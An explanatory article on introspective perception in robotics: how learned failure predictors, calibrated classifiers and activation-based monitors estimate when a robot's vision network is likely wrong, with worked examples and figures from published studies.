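# Introspective perception and learned failure predictors in robot vision

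## What counts as a perception failure, and what it means to predict one

Introspective perception is a field of robotics that studies how a robot can judge, while it is running, whether to rely on its vision system's output. In the basic set-up, a neural network called the primary network turns each camera image into an estimate of something the robot needs, such as the distance to nearby surfaces or the positions of pedestrians, and a controller steers and brakes according to that estimate. The primary network returns an estimate for every image, including images with glare, motion blur or a puddle that mirrors the ceiling, and its wrong estimates have the same format as its correct ones.

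During development, engineers can check the network's outputs against labelled answers. Once the robot is at work, those answers are not available, so a team has to record the frames and label them afterwards to learn how the network did. Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) discuss this as the oracle problem in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The network's own confidence score cannot replace the labels, because networks can produce wrong outputs with high confidence. Older safety engineering uses simple rules, such as stopping a factory robot when a laser shows too little room to brake safely. Such rules are not enough for a car in traffic, which has to distinguish pedestrians from moving cars. Neither a simple laser reading nor a rule about raw pixel values can do that, so the car has to depend on the network.

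### How large an error is acceptable

An image classifier's output is either right or wrong, but a network that estimates a distance or a steering angle always has some error, so defining a failure requires a threshold. This threshold, called the tolerance, is the largest error in the primary network's output that is acceptable for the task. If ŷ is the estimate, y the true value and τ the tolerance, a failure is an output with |ŷ − y| > τ. The number of failures also depends on whether one counts pixels, objects, frames or whole episodes, such as a drive from start to finish.

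In depth estimation, a fixed error threshold can count harmless errors as failures and miss dangerous ones. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) tested a network that estimates depth from two side-by-side cameras, and labelled a pixel as a failure when its depth was off by more than 1.0 m. Suppose a robot with that tolerance drives down a corridor, planning 5 m ahead. The end wall is 12 m away, but the network places it at 10.5 m. Every pixel on the wall, possibly a third of the image, is then a failure, although the robot drives exactly as it would with perfect depth because none of the paths it is considering come near the wall. If the network also places a chair 0.9 m away at 1.7 m, the 0.8 m error is within tolerance, but the robot may well hit the chair.

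One remedy is to define failure by what the robot would do with the output. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) checked whether each point in a grid on the floor in front of a wheeled robot was free of obstacles within a radius of 10 cm, once with the robot's stereo vision and once with a depth sensor that served as the reference. A disagreement between the two counted as a failure. Errors beyond the grid, such as those on a distant wall, did not count. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used a similar definition for a small drone in a forest. The drone chose among 78 candidate trajectories, each 5 m long, and the score for a frame was the fraction that the vision system correctly labelled as collision-free or collision-prone. This is much closer to what matters, but it is still an average, so a frame with 77 of 78 trajectories right scores almost 99% even if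 the drone then flies the mislabelled one.

The direction of a depth error also matters. The robot stops needlessly for a phantom obstacle when the estimated depth is too small, and it can collide with a real one when the estimate is too large. Rabiee and Biswas call these errors false positives and false negatives, respectively, but in the literature on monitors, a "false positive" usually means a needless alarm about the network.

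The harm an error does also depends on the robot's state. Sena Ferreira and colleagues cite work on a simulated car in which obstacle detector errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances to other vehicles. In principle, then, the tolerance should change as the robot moves. They consider this a promising direction that monitor builders had not yet pursued.

### Failure predictors and error proxies

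A failure predictor is a model that scores how likely the primary network's current output is to be a failure. To build one, engineers run the primary network on recorded images and compare its outputs with those of a supervisor, which is a better sensor, a slower algorithm or a human annotator whose output they treat as the truth. They then train the predictor on the recorded errors to estimate, from the image, how large the error will be or how likely it is to exceed the tolerance. At run time, the predictor works without the supervisor.

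Rabiee and Biswas put this in general form in their 2023 paper. They model the primary network's estimate as the true value plus an error drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the image. The failure predictor approximates that distribution. For depth, they simplify it to three cases: within tolerance, too near, and too far. Because the distribution is specific to one network, a team that retrains the primary network must also update the failure predictor.

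An error proxy is a quantity that nobody has trained on recorded failures but that engineers use as if it measured the chance of failure. A common one is the disagreement within an ensemble, which is a set of copies of the network trained from different random starting points. If the copies' depth estimates for a pixel have a combined standard deviation of σ metres, and one assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of an error above 1 m is

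p(failure) = 1 − erf(1 / (√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function of statistics. A σ of 1 m gives a failure probability of 32%, a σ of 0.5 m gives 4.6%, and a σ of 0.25 m gives 0.006%. The formula is only as good as σ. Copies that agree closely on the same wrong depth produce a small σ and a failure probability near zero, and whether copies do tend to err together is a question about correlated errors that the formula cannot answer.

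The word "introspection" is used for both approaches, which causes some confusion. Grimmett, Paul and colleagues introduced it in *Knowing When We Don't Know* as a property of a classifier. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues call a classifier introspective if its probabilities are appropriate, so that it is confident when it is right and makes mistakes only with high uncertainty. They want this because a robot that weighs the harm of a collision against the harm of a delay will stop when the probabilities are near even, so an uncertain mistake does little damage, while a confident one sends the robot forward.

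Daftry and colleagues use "introspection" for a separate model that predicts the vision system's failures from the input. They argue that it may be feasible to predict that an image is difficult even when the system cannot produce the right output for it. A separate model also works with any vision system, including one that produces no probabilities. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas compare the two usages and call the separate model more rigorous. Sena Ferreira and colleagues consider independence from the primary network convenient for engineers, but they think it makes failures harder to anticipate, because a model that reads only the camera image has no access to the primary network's internal activity. In both usages, introspection means a perception system's ability to assess how much its own output can be trusted on the current input.

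### Uncertain, unfamiliar and wrong

Researchers usually sort the uncertainty behind perception errors into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Rabiee and Biswas give the examples of a network estimating depth in a shadowed part of a scene and a classifier distinguishing different flowers that look alike. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data or an unsuitable model, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Their example is a network trained to label the regions of outdoor scenes and then used on an indoor one.

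Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Rabiee and Biswas classify a stereo algorithm's trouble with blank, textureless surfaces as epistemic, because such surfaces violate an assumption of the algorithm. But the trouble could also be called aleatoric, because the image of a white wall lacks the information needed to match points between two cameras. A different model might infer the wall from its edges and the floor, which supports their classification but also makes the label depend on which models one is willing to consider. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, since collecting more data helps with epistemic uncertainty, while slowing down or adding a sensor helps with aleatoric uncertainty. It makes no difference to the controller, because a depth error of 2 m is equally dangerous whatever caused it.

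Much work on monitoring tries to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection, because a network is expected to do well on images like its training images and badly on others. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should not aim to detect unfamiliarity. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and want a monitor to reject inputs outside it. Two networks trained on the same data will generally have different scopes, even though a definition of familiarity based on that data is the same for both.

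Their illustration uses a standard image classifier and a set of small photographs that they made progressively brighter. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at the next three brightness levels. At the most extreme level, where the images look nothing like the training set, the classifier still labelled a washed-out cat as a cat. A monitor for unfamiliarity would reject that image, and the robot would lose a correct answer. The classifier also labelled a frog in one of the unaltered images as a ship. Nothing about that photograph is unusual for the dataset, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would let the mistake through. The classifier made this sort of mistake on about 6% of the unaltered test images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that such mistakes often occur even on the training set, because classifiers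 rarely fit their training data perfectly.

Unfamiliarity does imply failure in one case, when an image shows a category that the classifier has no label for, because every available answer is then wrong. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also practical because it requires no recorded failures, which may be scarce. Guérin and colleagues accept that developers may have only ordinary training data when they build a monitor, but they object to testing the monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images. They report that good scores on that test can give a false impression of safety, and developers can easily measure how many actual errors the monitor catches because labelled test sets exist.

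More recent work keeps both ideas and separates them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They distinguish monitors that check the specified operating conditions, monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs and monitors that check for inputs the model handles badly. They note that a threatening input need not produce a failure, since the model may be robust to it. They add that some failures come from faults that don't appear in the input, so a predictor that reads only the camera image cannot catch them.

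### Counting alarms

A failure predictor outputs a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Each output of the primary network then has one of four outcomes. Take 10,000 frames of which 1% are failures, and an invented predictor that at its current threshold catches 80 of the 100 failures and raises an alarm on 5% of the acceptable frames:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
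|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 80 caught failures | 20 missed failures | 100 |
| Acceptable output | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct silences | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that raise an alarm, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms raised on actual failures, 80 out of 575, or about 14%. Accuracy is of little use when failures are rare. This predictor is right on 94.9% of frames, but one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99%.

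The cameras in the *IVOA* experiments ran at 30 frames a second, so 10,000 frames last about five and a half minutes. Over that time, 495 false alarms average about three every two seconds, but they would probably come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike. The misses would probably cluster too. Twenty missed frames could be one obstacle that the robot failed to detect for two thirds of a second, or twenty separate obstacles, and the table does not show which.

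Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is a popular summary. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable output, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether, for example, 10% of the outputs with a predicted failure probability of 10% fail. It also doesn't depend on how rare failures are. If only 10 of the 10,000 frames were failures, the same predictor would keep its recall, false alarm rate and area under the curve, but its precision would fall from 14% to under 2%.

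Published figures also need careful interpretation. In the simulated depth test with the 1.0 m tolerance, Rabiee and Biswas report a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.87 for their failure predictor. They also report a recall of 0.50 for an error proxy that flagged almost no pixels, which therefore cannot have caught half of the failures. The numbers fit if each one is the average of two values, one for the failing pixels and one for the acceptable pixels. That assumption implies that about 2.5% of the pixels were failures, that the failure predictor caught roughly 80% of them and flagged about 5% of the acceptable pixels, and that only about 27% of its alarms were correct.

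## Classifiers that become less confident on unfamiliar inputs: the work before deep learning

Before deep networks, robot vision systems often computed a few hundred hand-designed features from an image patch and gave them to a classifier, which returned the probability that the patch showed a traffic light or a pedestrian. In two papers from 2013 and 2016, Grimmett and colleagues compared the classifiers that roboticists commonly used for this and argued that some types return much safer probabilities than others, even when they make equally few mistakes. A classifier's uncertainty is an error proxy, but their argument gives a reason to expect the uncertainty of the safer types to rise when they are likely to be wrong.

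### Averaging over plausible models

Machine learning methods generally assume that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. This assumption routinely fails for robots. A parked car looks different in rain or at dusk, and over months of driving a robot will pass kinds of object missing from its training set. Grimmett and colleagues expect larger training sets to make such cases rarer but never to eliminate them, so the classifier will sometimes be wrong. Because the robot can tolerate a dangerous mistake only when the classifier is uncertain, the classifier needs to become less certain as inputs become less like its training data.

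Whether a classifier becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs depends on how it uses its training data. If the training images of two road signs are drawn as two clusters of points on a sheet of paper, many different straight lines can separate the clusters. A new point inside one of the clusters falls on the same side of every line. Further away the lines spread apart, and a point may lie to the left of some and to the right of others. A method that keeps only one line can be very confident about that distant point, while one that averages the predictions from all the plausible lines returns a probability closer to one half.

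Support vector machines (SVMs) keep one boundary, the one with the widest margin between the classes. An SVM outputs a signed distance from that boundary, and engineers convert it to a probability with an S-shaped curve that they fit to held-out data. LogitBoost adds up the outputs of many small models, usually decision trees, trained one after another, and it also ends up with a single boundary. A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) averages instead. It assigns each input x a hidden score f, and the training data determine a probability distribution for f rather than a single value. If that distribution is approximately normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the probability of the class is

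p(class | x) = ∫ Φ(f) p(f | x, training data) df = Φ(μ / √(1 + s²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the mean score is 2. If the training data fix the score exactly, so that s = 0, the probability is 98%. If the input is unfamiliar and s = 3, the same mean score gives only 74%.

A GPC is slow because it needs a matrix with one row and one column for every training example. The Informative Vector Machine (IVM) is a faster version that keeps only the most informative examples, which made up 40% of the training set in the 2016 tests. The comparison also included a random forest of 500 decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data and features. The forest's probability for a class is the share of trees that vote for that class, so the forest averages over a sample of boundaries.

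### From a probability to a decision

To compare classifiers, Grimmett and colleagues measure uncertainty by normalised entropy. For c classes with probabilities p₁ to p_c, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log_c pᵢ.

The normalized entropy is 0 when the classifier assigns one class a probability of 100%, and 1 when it assigns all classes the same probability. With two classes, the entropy is 0.47 when one class has a probability of 90%, 0.08 at 99% and 0.01 at 99.9%.

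The robot chooses its action by expected loss. Each action a has a cost L(a, Cᵢ) in each possible state of the world Cᵢ, and the robot takes the action with the smallest value of

L(a) = Σ L(a, Cᵢ) p(Cᵢ).

Suppose that hitting an obstacle has a loss of 3, a needless stop has a loss of 1, and correct actions have no loss. If the classifier assigns a 30% probability to an obstacle, driving on has an expected loss of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and stopping has an expected loss of 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, so the robot stops. If both losses were 1, the robot would drive on, because the expected loss would be 0.3 for driving on and 0.7 for stopping. In general, if the loss for a collision is R times the loss for a needless stop, the robot drives on only when the probability of an obstacle is below 1/(1 + R). That limit is 25% for R = 3 and about 0.1% for R = 1,000.

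If there is an obstacle, the classifier that gave it a 30% probability is wrong, but the robot still stops. If a classifier gives the same obstacle a probability of one in a million, the robot moves forward even at R = 1,000. Choosing the costs more carefully cannot fix this, because the rule multiplies every cost by a misleading probability. Costs also differ between applications. In automatic emergency braking, an unnecessary stop has the higher cost, so the dangerous mistake is a confident detection of something that does not exist.

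### Road signs that the classifiers had never seen

For the 2016 paper, Grimmett and colleagues trained seven classifiers to distinguish German stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, using 200 images of each. On 400 more images of the same two signs, all seven had perfect precision and recall. They then tested the classifiers on five other kinds of sign. Neither label is correct for these, so the entropy should be close to 1. They repeated the test 40 times for each unseen sign, with new samples of images and features. The table gives the lowest and highest mean entropy across the five signs.

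| Classifier | Boundaries behind each answer | Lowest mean entropy | Highest mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVM | weighted average | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Non-linear GPC | weighted average | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Linear GPC | weighted average | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 500 trees | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Non-linear SVM | one | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Linear SVM | one | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| LogitBoost | one | 0.01 | 0.06 |

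LogitBoost's typical entropy of about 0.02 corresponds to assigning a probability of 99.8% to a wrong label, such as "stop sign" for a roadworks sign. Precision and recall on the two trained signs did not reveal this overconfidence. The GPCs and the IVM did much better, but their lowest entropies still correspond to a probability of about 88% for a wrong label. In the initial run, the 70 km/h speed limit produced the most confidence of the unseen signs, which the researchers attribute to its resemblance to the lorry sign.

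The advantage of averaging was smaller in the original experiment. Grimmett and colleagues trained on the same two signs in 2013. On one unseen sign, the non-linear GPC had a mean entropy of 0.259, against 0.255 for the non-linear SVM. The linear GPC was less uncertain than the non-linear SVM on three of the five unseen signs. The 2013 classifiers had 400 training images per sign rather than 200. This may explain part of the difference, since more data tends to make these classifiers more confident.

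### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

A robot more often has to find one kind of object against a background that could contain anything. Grimmett and colleagues tested this task with traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians and cars, training on 200 to 250 examples of the object and 500 background patches. They kept the training sets small partly so that rare, serious mistakes would happen often enough to count. On traffic lights, all seven classifiers had similar overall accuracy. The GPCs and the IVM had higher entropy on their mistakes than the SVMs and LogitBoost, but they were also less certain about many correct answers. A robot that accepted only confident answers would therefore have to look again or ask for help more often.

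The researchers then applied the stop-or-go rule to the classifiers' probabilities, keeping the penalty for a false detection at 1 and raising the penalty for a missed object from 1 to 10 million. They first reported that the classifiers that average make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents. They later published a correction because the software that calibrated the SVMs never returned probabilities between roughly one in a million and 0.25%, and moved some values in that range to below one in a million. Under the 1/(1 + R) rule, an obstacle probability of 0.25% makes the robot stop once the penalty for a collision is more than 399 times the penalty for a needless stop. With a probability below one in a million, the robot drives on until that ratio reaches about a million. The fault therefore greatly inflated the penalties for some of the SVMs' mistakes.

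Repairing the fault improved the non-linear SVM the most. The linear SVM and LogitBoost still had the highest costs on traffic lights, and both SVMs still made costly mistakes on pedestrians. In additional runs, the linear GPC also made catastrophic mistakes on cars. Grimmett and colleagues now concluded that the GPCs were slightly more introspective than the SVMs, but that the differences did not seem to tangibly affect decisions.

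The correction does not affect the reasoning about costs. The researchers simulated two classifiers, each wrong 25% of the time. One was equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence, and the other made mistakes only when its probabilities were near one half. The second had an equal or lower total cost at every cost ratio. Confining mistakes to uncertain answers would thus be very useful to a robot, but the experiments give only weak evidence that averaging over models does this well enough to matter.

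### Uncertainty about everything, and the trouble with distance

The random forest avoided the most serious errors, but only because its probabilities were rarely far from one half. As the penalty for missing an object rises, a robot using it soon stops for almost everything. Yet the forest's answers were often good, with 100% precision and 90% recall on traffic lights, so its probabilities greatly understated its reliability. Grimmett and colleagues call it perhaps introspective but less useful than a classifier that can also be confident when it is right. A low number of confident mistakes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers were confident.

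A numerical standard for the probabilities would rule out both extremes. Grimmett and colleagues propose that classifications with an uncertainty of 0.9 should be wrong one time in ten. They presumably mean a confidence of 0.9, in which case the standard is ordinary calibration. If they meant a normalised entropy of 0.9, the corresponding probability would be about 68%, and a calibrated classifier would be wrong about a third of the time.

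A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as unfamiliar. A GPC measures the similarity of two inputs with a function called a kernel. In the non-linear version, similarity falls towards zero as the feature values move apart. For an input that resembles no training example, the mean score returns to zero and the probability to one half, as desired. The probability from a non-linear SVM with the same kernel also settles at a fixed value far from the training data, but that value depends on the fitted boundary and calibration curve and need not be near one half. This probably explains why, in the 2013 results, the SVM's entropy stayed close to 0.3 on four of the five unseen signs, equivalent to about 94% confidence. In a linear GPC, the mean μ and standard deviation s of the score both grow in proportion to distance. The ratio μ / √(1 + s²) therefore levels off instead of falling to zero,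 so the classifier can remain confident about very distant inputs even though it averages over possible boundaries.

Even with a suitable kernel, an unfamiliar object may not be far from the training data. Training selects kernel settings that suit the known classes, and an object of a new class may fall in the middle of one of them. The 70 km/h sign is a mild example. Grimmett and colleagues admit that they can only hope this does not happen, and that the possibility calls into question the use of kernel distance as a measure of uncertainty. Distance also does not help detect mistakes on ordinary-looking images, such as the frog that Guérin and colleagues' classifier labelled as a ship.

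### Choosing which images a person should label

A less demanding use of uncertainty is active learning, in which a person labels only the images the classifier is least certain about, and engineers then retrain it with those labels added. Self-driving cars often rely on maps that mark the positions of traffic lights and signs, and people make these maps largely by hand. *Driven Learning for Driving*, by Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, used active learning to reduce this work. In each round, the system selected up to 50 image patches with a normalised entropy above 0.97, which means a traffic-light probability between about 40% and 60%.

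To test whether the IVM selected more informative images than an SVM, they trained both on the same 400 patches and let each select up to 50 from a new set of 1,000. They then trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each of the two enlarged sets. Over 100 repetitions, both types of classifier performed better after training on the IVM's selection. The difference was statistically significant but small, because precision and recall were already above 95%. In a test over 11 rounds, the IVM started worse than the SVM, overtook it by the third round and stayed ahead. For both classifiers, selecting by entropy worked better than selecting at random.

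Triebel and colleagues also limited the training set to 550 examples by discarding the least informative ones after each round, and found no loss of performance on this dataset. In a separate test on 11,000 patches, accepting only answers with an entropy below 0.5 gave about 6,000 correct classifications and fewer than 10 wrong ones. A person making a map can check the remaining 5,000 or so later, but a moving car cannot defer nearly half of its decisions. Active learning also fails to correct confident mistakes, such as a traffic light labeled as background, because a person labels only the examples the classifier is uncertain about.

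### The same idea in neural networks

Researchers extended the averaging argument to deep learning with Bayesian neural networks, which replace a single set of weights with a probability distribution over them. This distribution can't feasibly be computed exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, randomly switches off parts of the network and compares the resulting outputs. In *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Feng, Durner and colleagues (2021) tested two such approximations on photographs of household objects, including some from categories outside the training set. The area under the ROC curve for detecting these unknown objects rose from 0.66 with an ordinary network to 0.78 with both approximations, although some of the objects still received confident labels.

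## Separate models trained to predict the network's errors

Engineers who do not want to rely on a network's own uncertainty can train a separate failure predictor on the network's recorded mistakes. They first train the primary network and freeze its weights, then collect its mistakes on labelled images outside its training set. Using the training images would make the network look too reliable, because it usually makes fewer mistakes on them than on new images.

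Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, followed this procedure with KITTI, a set of 7,481 labelled photographs taken from a car. They trained an object detector on 60% of the images, ran it on another 20% (only about 1,500 images) to collect mistakes for training the failure predictor, and tested the predictor on the rest. They also weighted each failure by the ratio of acceptable frames to failures, so if one frame in ten is a failure, each failure counts nine times as much as an acceptable frame. Without such weighting, a predictor can do well in training by never predicting a failure.

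Engineers can use another set of held-out images to set the alarm threshold, for example at the score that only 5% of acceptable outputs exceed. The false alarm rate will then be about 5%, as long as the robot's surroundings resemble those images. The miss rate depends on how well the predictor separates failures from acceptable outputs.

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) gave several reasons why engineers who can predict a network's mistakes from an image often can't use the same information to train a better primary network. Knowing that a network has mislabelled part of an image does not reveal which of the other 20 labels is right. The predictor can also use information that is hard to build into the primary network, such as the overall layout of a scene when the network works on small patches. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no decisions, because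 knowing that "yes" is wrong reveals the right answer. Even then, a predictor can identify images on which the answer is unreliable, such as black-and-white photographs for a classifier that detects red objects.

### Predictors that use only the image

Zhang and colleagues' predictor, ALERT, computes 14 standard descriptions of an image, such as its colour, texture and layout, and passes them to a support vector machine. They used the same design to predict the errors of systems that label image regions, find the vanishing points of a room or estimate how memorable a photograph is. One of these systems labelled each pixel in a ground robot's images as grass, asphalt, sky or one of five other categories. ALERT gave poor scores to frames with strong shadows or bad exposure.

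ALERT ranked images better than chance in these tests, but where the vision system had its own confidence score, that score often ranked them better still. The sum of the two scores ranked them better than either score alone, so the image contained some information about errors that the confidence score lacked. Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers for visual attributes, such as whether a person is wearing sunglasses, on categories missing from the classifiers' training data. Here ALERT beat the classifiers' confidence on most of the four datasets. It had learned from failures on other unfamiliar categories, whereas the classifiers' training had not related their confidence to such failures. ALERT's input was the classifiers' outputs, so the improvement did not come from extra visual information.

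Zhang and colleagues report that ALERT raised a vision system's total score by up to seven times, but this gain probably reflects a very low starting score. The system received 1 point for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They write that they set the tolerance so that 65% of images counted as correct. In that case, always answering would average 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.475 points per image, and declining exactly when wrong would average 0.65, only 1.4 times as much. The reported gain is possible if 65% of the images counted as wrong, because always answering would then average just 0.025 points.

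Daftry and colleagues replaced the hand-designed descriptions with a neural network for their forest drone. One branch processes the current frame, and the other processes optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel across several consecutive frames. Optical flow is useful because sudden rotation, which disturbs the drone's depth estimates, may not be visible in a single frame. Each branch has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Another layer combines the branches, and a linear support vector machine turns the result into a failure score between 0 and 1.

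The researchers trained the predictor on 50,000 images from summer and winter flights and validated it on 10,000 more. They kept continuous stretches of video together when dividing the data, because a random split would have put nearly identical frames in both sets. The predictor ranked frames better than the depth estimator's own variance did, and the same was true for two other depth estimators. For the least accurate of the three estimators, ranking by variance was close to chance. ALERT often lost to the system's own confidence, so the value of an image-only predictor seems to depend heavily on how good that confidence is.

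In flight, a score above 0.5 made the drone abandon its plan and move for three seconds without rotating, so that it could take better images from another position. With this system it flew over 1,000 m on average before the pilot had to intervene, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 m/s, and it did clearly better than without the system. Daftry and colleagues did not try the same manoeuvre at random times, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from predicting failures rather than from the manoeuvre itself. The alarms included overexposed frames, fast rotations and open ground, which differed from the forest scenes. The flights had no reference depth, so nobody could check whether those alarms marked real failures.

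### Learning the probability of the true class

Using a classifier's own probabilities to detect its errors takes fewer resources than training a separate model. The usual confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, where softmax is the function that converts the network's final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a classifier gives a pedestrian a 65% probability of being a cyclist, 25% of being a pedestrian and 10% of being a car. Its confidence in this wrong answer is 65%, and a correct answer could easily have the same score. Because the score is always the highest of the probabilities, it tends to be high for mistakes as well.

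Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed using the probability of the true class instead, which is 25% in this example. The network's answer must be right if this probability is above 1/2, because no other class can be more probable. It must be wrong if the probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, because some other class must be more probable. With ten classes, only values between 10% and 50% leave doubt. In their tests on small photographs of ten kinds of object, right and wrong answers overlapped very little in that range.

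The true class is unknown at run time, so Corbière and colleagues trained a network called ConfidNet to estimate its probability. ConfidNet takes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and passes them through five fully connected layers. Training minimizes the average of

(ĉ − c*)²,

where c* is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class and ĉ is ConfidNet's estimate. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the classifier's earlier layers for ConfidNet's use and left the classifier itself unchanged. The rules about 1/2 and 1/K apply only to c*. If ConfidNet estimates 80%, the answer can still be wrong.

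Corbière and colleagues also tried a simpler target, 1 for correct answers and 0 for mistakes, and got slightly worse results. On the ten-class photographs, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors was 48.0% with the simple target and 49.9% with the true-class probability. On CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel, the figures were 49.0% and 50.5%. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) suggests that the true-class probability helps because it carries more information than a right-or-wrong label, which is valuable when mistakes are scarce. The predictor can also learn from near-mistakes, such as a correct answer with a true-class probability of 55%, which the simple target labels the same as one with 99%.

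ConfidNet also beat the maximum softmax probability on every dataset, but by widely varying amounts. The area rose from 37.7% to 57.4% for a small network that reads handwritten digits, but only from 48.5% to 50.5% on the road scenes, which are closest to a robot's task. Making ConfidNet deeper doesn't seem to help, according to *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on the same method.

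Corbière and colleagues trained their failure predictor on the classifier's own training images, whereas most are trained on held-out images. When they used a held-out 10% instead, the result for the small digit network fell from 57.3% to 33.4%, because an accurate network makes very few mistakes on a small held-out set. Held-out images worked slightly better on a 100-class dataset, where the classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. If the other 90% of the images formed the training set, every 100 images contained about 4.0 training errors and 3.4 held-out errors, so the two sets supplied similar numbers of errors. The held-out errors were presumably more like those on the test images. A team with plenty of labelled driving data can probably train on held-out images without losing much.

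### Predictors that use internal activations

Confidence scores are less helpful for object detectors. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score, so a pedestrian it misses has no box and no score. The detector's internal activations may still contain traces of the pedestrian or of the conditions that caused the miss.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, trained a classifier on these activations. They scored the detector's output on each frame by its mean average precision (mAP), which combines missed objects, false boxes and badly placed boxes into a number between 0 and 1, averaged over the object categories. A frame counted as a failure if its mAP was below a chosen threshold. For each channel in the detector's last convolutional layer, they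 computed the mean, maximum and standard deviation over the channel's grid of activations and gave these values to the classifier.

The failure predictor was tested with two versions of a detector on KITTI and BDD100K, a more varied collection of driving videos. When training and test images came from the same dataset, the predictor's area under the ROC curve was between 0.80 and 0.90. Ranking frames by the average confidence of the detector's boxes gave between 0.32 and 0.67. At the chosen threshold, however, the predictor caught only 52% to 66% of the failing frames.

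A much simpler predictor might have done about as well on KITTI. Rahman and colleagues also ranked frames by the number of confident boxes, expecting crowded scenes to cause more failures. With the larger detector this gave an area of 0.110, so failures were far more common in frames with few boxes. Reversing the ranking would give 0.890, better than the trained predictor's 0.846. In frames with few boxes, the detector may have missed objects, or there may be so few objects that a single mistake sharply lowers the mAP. On BDD100K the reversed count would reach only about 0.64, against 0.80 to 0.82 for the trained predictor, so activations were more useful there.

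The predictor transferred unevenly to new surroundings. After training on KITTI, it had an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.82 on BDD100K, but the larger detector's predictor fell to 0.587 when it was trained on BDD100K and tested on KITTI. It still caught 81.4% of the failures there, a higher share than on familiar data, but with more than a quarter of correct cases flagged as failures. If a ROC curve has area A and passes through a point with recall r, the false alarm rate at that point is at least 1 − A/r. For this predictor, the minimum is 1 − 0.587/0.814, or 28%, and the actual rate was probably much higher.

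*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), a second paper by the same researchers, predicts the mAP over windows of ten frames, because tiny changes in viewpoint can make the value for a single frame jump. It divides the values into five ranges and compares three sources of information for one detector. Across four combinations of datasets, a predictor based on the confidence, size and overlap of the boxes chose the wrong range 39% to 59% of the time. The error was 36% to 44% with activations from the last layer and 18% to 35% with activations from many layers. The windows make the predictions steadier, but good frames in a window can hide a brief, serious miss.

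Averaging over categories can also hide a missed object. Keser and Knoll therefore count a frame as a failure if the detector misses even one labelled object. Their predictor, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), summarizes each of four detector layers as a list of numbers. It then combines the lists with a small transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each item in a sequence. They compared LFA with two methods by Yatbaz and colleagues that use only the detector's last layer. One uses the activations as they are, and the other first suppresses the less informative ones. A fourth predictor uses the detector's confidence scores. Each cell in the table gives the area under the ROC curve, followed by the miss rate.

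| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer | Last layer, weak activations suppressed | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854, 18% | 0.891, 6% | 0.887, 6% | 0.912, 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735, 31% | 0.793, 20% | 0.772, 46% | 0.842, 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798, 42% | 0.774, 33% | 0.770, 39% | 0.805, 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701, 17% | 0.697, 4% | 0.699, 7% | 0.716, 3% |

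LFA has the largest area under the curve in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it misses 21% of the failing frames, while the single-layer predictors miss 6%. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making few errors on KITTI. But if their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, refer to the failing frames, most of the test frames probably contained an error. A robot runs at one threshold, and a larger area, which reflects ranking over all thresholds, doesn't guarantee fewer misses at that one.

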